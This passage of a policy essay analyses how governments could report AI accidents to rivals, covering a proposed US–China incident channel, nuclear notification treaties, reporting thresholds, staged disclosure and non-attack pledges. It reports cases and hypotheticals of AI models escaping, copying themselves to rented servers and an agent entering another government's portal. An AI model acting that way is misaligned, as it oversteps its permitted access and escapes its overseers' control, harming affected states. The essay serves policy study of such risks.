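In a public apology to Australia over the Medicare breach, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Many companies would want to know what had happened before telling a government. Both companies' delays can be explained without fear of foreign sabotage, although a company that did fear it would be unlikely to say so.

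### Reactions abroad

In Europe and Australia, the argument has been about how soon and how fully companies report. China's reaction is harder to separate from its wider position on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed warnings about uncontrolled AI from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. Trump dismissed similar fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. A government that regards talk of runaway AI as a rival's ploy may not believe an accident report, which would make it less likely to attack but also less likely to search its own networks for copies of the AI.

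Later that autumn, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their export control list. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the ministries' reasons included the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly. The measure would restrict what Chinese companies send abroad, so it is a precaution against risks from China's own technology, though it may also give China leverage in its trade dispute with the United States.

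Under the broad test in *Superintelligence Strategy*, any rival that found OpenAI's project unacceptably risky could have treated the July admission as grounds for sabotage. China, the rival best able to carry out such sabotage, agreed to talks with the United States two months later. Coverage of the talks by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and by EconoTimes mentions no threat against American data centers and no Russian reaction to the intrusions, though a threat made in private would not appear in such coverage.

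These cases are weak evidence about the fear of attack. Companies decided when to disclose them, so no government had to weigh the risk of foreign attack first. The harm was also small. Most of the reported intrusions exposed no personal data, and Fischer and Presta write that none has clearly met the legal definition of a critical safety incident in California, New York or Illinois. The known victims were in friendly countries, such as Australia, that were unlikely to attack an American data center.

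The three intrusions hardly belong in the same sample as the seven peaceful admissions in the historical record, because a company's admission to a victim or regulator differs from a government's admission to a rival. Even if they were included, ten peaceful outcomes would rule out only risks of attack above about 26 percent, compared with 35 percent for seven. At most, the new cases are evidence that news of a minor escape at a leading company does not by itself cause an international crisis.

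### The warning channel

On September 20, 2026, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" and presented the idea as a means of communication rather than a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, kept export controls on AI chips, the subject China had pressed hardest to reopen, out of the talks. China's trade negotiator called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

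It accepted within the week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. On September 25 the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to superintelligence. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both agreements the next day, using the term "AI".

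Bessent discussed the channel again in a speech in New York on November 10, more than six weeks after the announcement, and still described it as something to be built. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for either nation to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. Shi and Liu (2026) covered the same speech for Chinese state media in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* and mentioned the dialogue but not the channel.

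Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention the channel. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which also reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Neither article shows whether the round of talks due in November had taken place.

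### What the channel leaves open

Neither government has publicly defined what would trigger a warning. The September proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security, while Bessent's November speech referred to "serious incidents" involving a country's own models. Bessent's wording would leave out some cases. For example, if an American company ran a Chinese model that anyone can download, and the model escaped, each government could say the other should report it.

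The deadline Bessent gave, "promptly", is also vague. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The idea came out of trade talks between economic officials. If a warning goes to a commerce ministry, it may not quickly reach the generals and intelligence chiefs who would plan an attack and whom the reporting government most needs to reassure.

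A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defense ministers, and China declined.

Neither government has promised in its published statements not to exploit a warning, so a country that reported an accident would be giving its rival information the rival could use for sabotage. The channel gives a government that already wants to report a better place to send a warning than a public inbox, but it does little for a government that stays silent out of fear.

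Experts who commented on the plan mostly expected mistrust to limit it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses, such as poor cybersecurity, and for agreed crisis procedures.

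### Two nuclear agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a similar system in 1971, when each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. Their Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War requires each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must also notify the other if its warning radars or satellites detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with them, when this could create a risk of war.

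The agreement also covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. In these, each side must act in a way that makes the other less likely to misinterpret its actions, and either may ask the other for information. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline the two governments set up in 1963. The hotline originally carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave both sides time to translate and consider them, although journalists have compared the AI channel to a "red telephone".

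In the 1971 agreement, neither side promised not to exploit the other's reports. Such a promise was hardly necessary, because a country that admitted to a runaway missile still had all its other missiles to deter an attack. Hiding the event would also have been pointless, since the other side's radar might pick up the missile within minutes. By contrast, a country's AI industry may be easier to sabotage than a nuclear arsenal, and its rival may never detect an escaped AI.

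Each government also decides for itself whether an incident creates a risk of war. Washington apparently did not think it had to report the false alarm of November 1979, eight years after the agreement.

The second model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happened must notify the affected states "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and then supply details as they become available, including the assumed or established cause. States must also keep contact points open around the clock, which would have prevented the misaddressed email in the Australian case.

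The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though under Article 3 they "may" do so. The five recognized nuclear powers, including China and the Soviet Union, declared that they would voluntarily report accidents involving their weapons. The Soviet Union reported the accident on its submarine K-219 a week after governments adopted the convention, before it came into force.

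Compliance since then has been patchy. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russia gave confusing accounts, and an American diplomat later blamed a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. If the diplomat was right, this was close to the kind of accident that Russia had said it would report. The United States did not attack in response to either event, but neither event gave Russia much reason to think that openness would have served it better.

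An AI agreement modeled on the 1986 convention would probably have the same gap. Governments might accept a duty to report accidents at commercial companies but keep reporting voluntary for military and secret projects. The duty would then not cover the accidents that frighten rivals most, such as a failed intelligence recursion in a secret laboratory.

### Which AI accidents would count

Proposals in 2026 for when to notify another government of an AI accident remain rudimentary. Bessent's September criterion, a threat to national security, is the closest to an official one. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

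American state laws are more precise, but they govern reports from companies to their own authorities. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition of an incident. If the US–China channel used that definition, it is unclear whether either government would have had to report any of the 2026 intrusions.

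The nuclear agreements suggest two other tests. The 1986 convention's test is whether an accident's effects could cross a border. The 1971 agreement's test is whether an event could create a risk of war, which for AI would mostly mean that a rival could mistake it for an attack. The table applies both tests to accidents discussed earlier.

| Accident | Could its effects cross a border? | Could a rival mistake it for an attack? |
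|---|---|---|
| A model escapes during a test and stays on the company's network | No | No |
| An agent enters another government's portal, as in Australia | Yes | Yes, if the portal belongs to a rival |
| A model copies itself to rented servers for two days | Yes, if any of the servers are abroad | Yes, if the copies do damage there |
| A company halts an intelligence recursion late | Not unless a model escapes | No |

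Under both tests, a government could keep the halted recursion secret, although MAIM's case for attack is strongest for that kind of project. This makes the tests easier for governments to accept, since none would have to disclose its most dangerous kind of project. It also leaves rivals uninformed about the danger MAIM is most meant to deter. Requiring governments to report recursions would close this gap, but they would then have to disclose the projects for which they most feared attack.

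The threshold governments set for reporting also affects how alarming each report is. In the earlier numerical example, a report raised the rival's estimate of danger from 0.05 to 0.24, enough to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose the two governments agreed to report minor escapes too, and the chance of a disclosure rose from 0.6 to 0.9 for dangerous projects and from 0.1 to 0.5 for safe ones. A report would then raise the estimate only to about 0.09, because most reports would come from safe projects. Silence would also become more reassuring, lowering the estimate to about 0.01. A low threshold therefore protects the government that reports, as long as both sides keep to it. But a serious warning could be overlooked among trivial ones, so reports would need a severity rating.

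### Making a report safer

A confidential report limits how many governments learn of the accident. In the earlier example of five states that could each sabotage a project, the chance that at least one found an accident unacceptable was 23 percent. If the government tells only its main rival, the chance falls to 5 percent, or to about 9 percent with a one-in-four chance that the report leaks to the other four. Confidentiality also makes the rival less willing to attack, because leaders who learn of an accident privately do not face a public demanding a response.

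But secrecy makes the report less believable, because a government can later deny a private message, whereas lying in public risks its reputation at home. The rival could also leak the report to embarrass the sender, and a government that remembers Iran's accusations of leaks by the IAEA will take that risk seriously.

Reporting an accident in stages would give a rival less information that could help it attack. The 1986 convention allows this, since a state gives the exact location "where appropriate", updates its information over time and may supply some in confidence. The schedule below is one possible version for AI, using the deadlines in American state laws.

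| Deadline | What the government reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | A system has escaped, nobody ordered it to, and it has reached these networks in the rival's country | The company, the site and the model's abilities |
| 72 hours | How to recognize copies, and whether they are still spreading | How the model got out |
| 15 days | The cause, the repair and the state of the project | Training methods and research logs |

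This schedule also addresses OpenAI's stated reason for waiting, because a company or government that can send a preliminary notice does not have to finish its investigation first. Staged disclosure could fail if the first notice is so vague that the rival suspects a trick, or if a later one contradicts it. Leaving out the location gives little protection to a large company whose data centers are visible in satellite images, but would help more with small or secret sites.

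Proof of shutdown weakens the case for an attack, as the numerical example showed. Outside audits could supply part of that proof. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed to several layers of controls and audits in a White House accord in September 2026. However, a Chinese official might not trust auditors working under an American accord.

Proof of shutdown conflicts with staged reporting because an idle data center reassures a rival only if the rival knows which data center to watch. If every report also obliges a company to stop work for months while competitors carry on, the company has a new reason to hide the next accident from its own government. A shorter pause, limited to the model that escaped and anything trained with its help, would be less convincing to rivals but easier for companies to accept.

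A pledge not to attack after a report would most directly affect whether the rival attacks, and it would have to cover covert sabotage as well as missiles. In the numerical example, attacking after a disclosure gained the rival only 2 units on average, so the pledge would hold if the rival lost more than that by breaking it, for instance by losing all future warnings. If the sabotage had only a one in four chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed 8 units. The pledge is therefore weakest against covert sabotage, the most likely form of attack, because a rival that is unlikely to be caught has the least to lose.

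India and Pakistan offer a partial precedent. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites every January. The exchange continued through their 1999 war over Kargil. Each country relies on the other's promise and its own ability to retaliate. AI companies' data centers would be easier to list, since most of their locations are already known, but the 1988 agreement does not cover untraceable sabotage.

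A pledge could also protect a government that lets its companies act recklessly and then reports the accidents to gain immunity. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system within ten days can escape penalties, but not if the violation was deliberate or criminal. A pledge between governments could likewise cover only accidents that a government reports before its rival finds out, and only while the project stays halted. Governments could still threaten a rival that deliberately raced, so supporters of MAIM could accept such a pledge. But courts oversee the aviation regulator, whereas a government whose rival broke the pledge would have nobody to appeal to.

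A neutral intermediary could check a report and remove details useful to an attacker before passing it on. This limits what the rival learns and gives it more reason to believe the rest. NASA runs the reporting system for pilots on behalf of the US aviation regulator and removes names before anyone else sees the reports. Switzerland has passed delicate messages between the United States and Iran since 1980. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents gives the IAEA a comparable role.

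Washington and Beijing would struggle to find an intermediary they both trust. It would need engineers who understand frontier AI, most of whom work for companies in those two countries. It would also hold records of both sides' worst failures, which would make it a prime target for spies. Checking a report takes time, during which copies of an escaped model could spread. The two governments could reduce that delay by sending the first alert directly and using the intermediary only for the fuller account.
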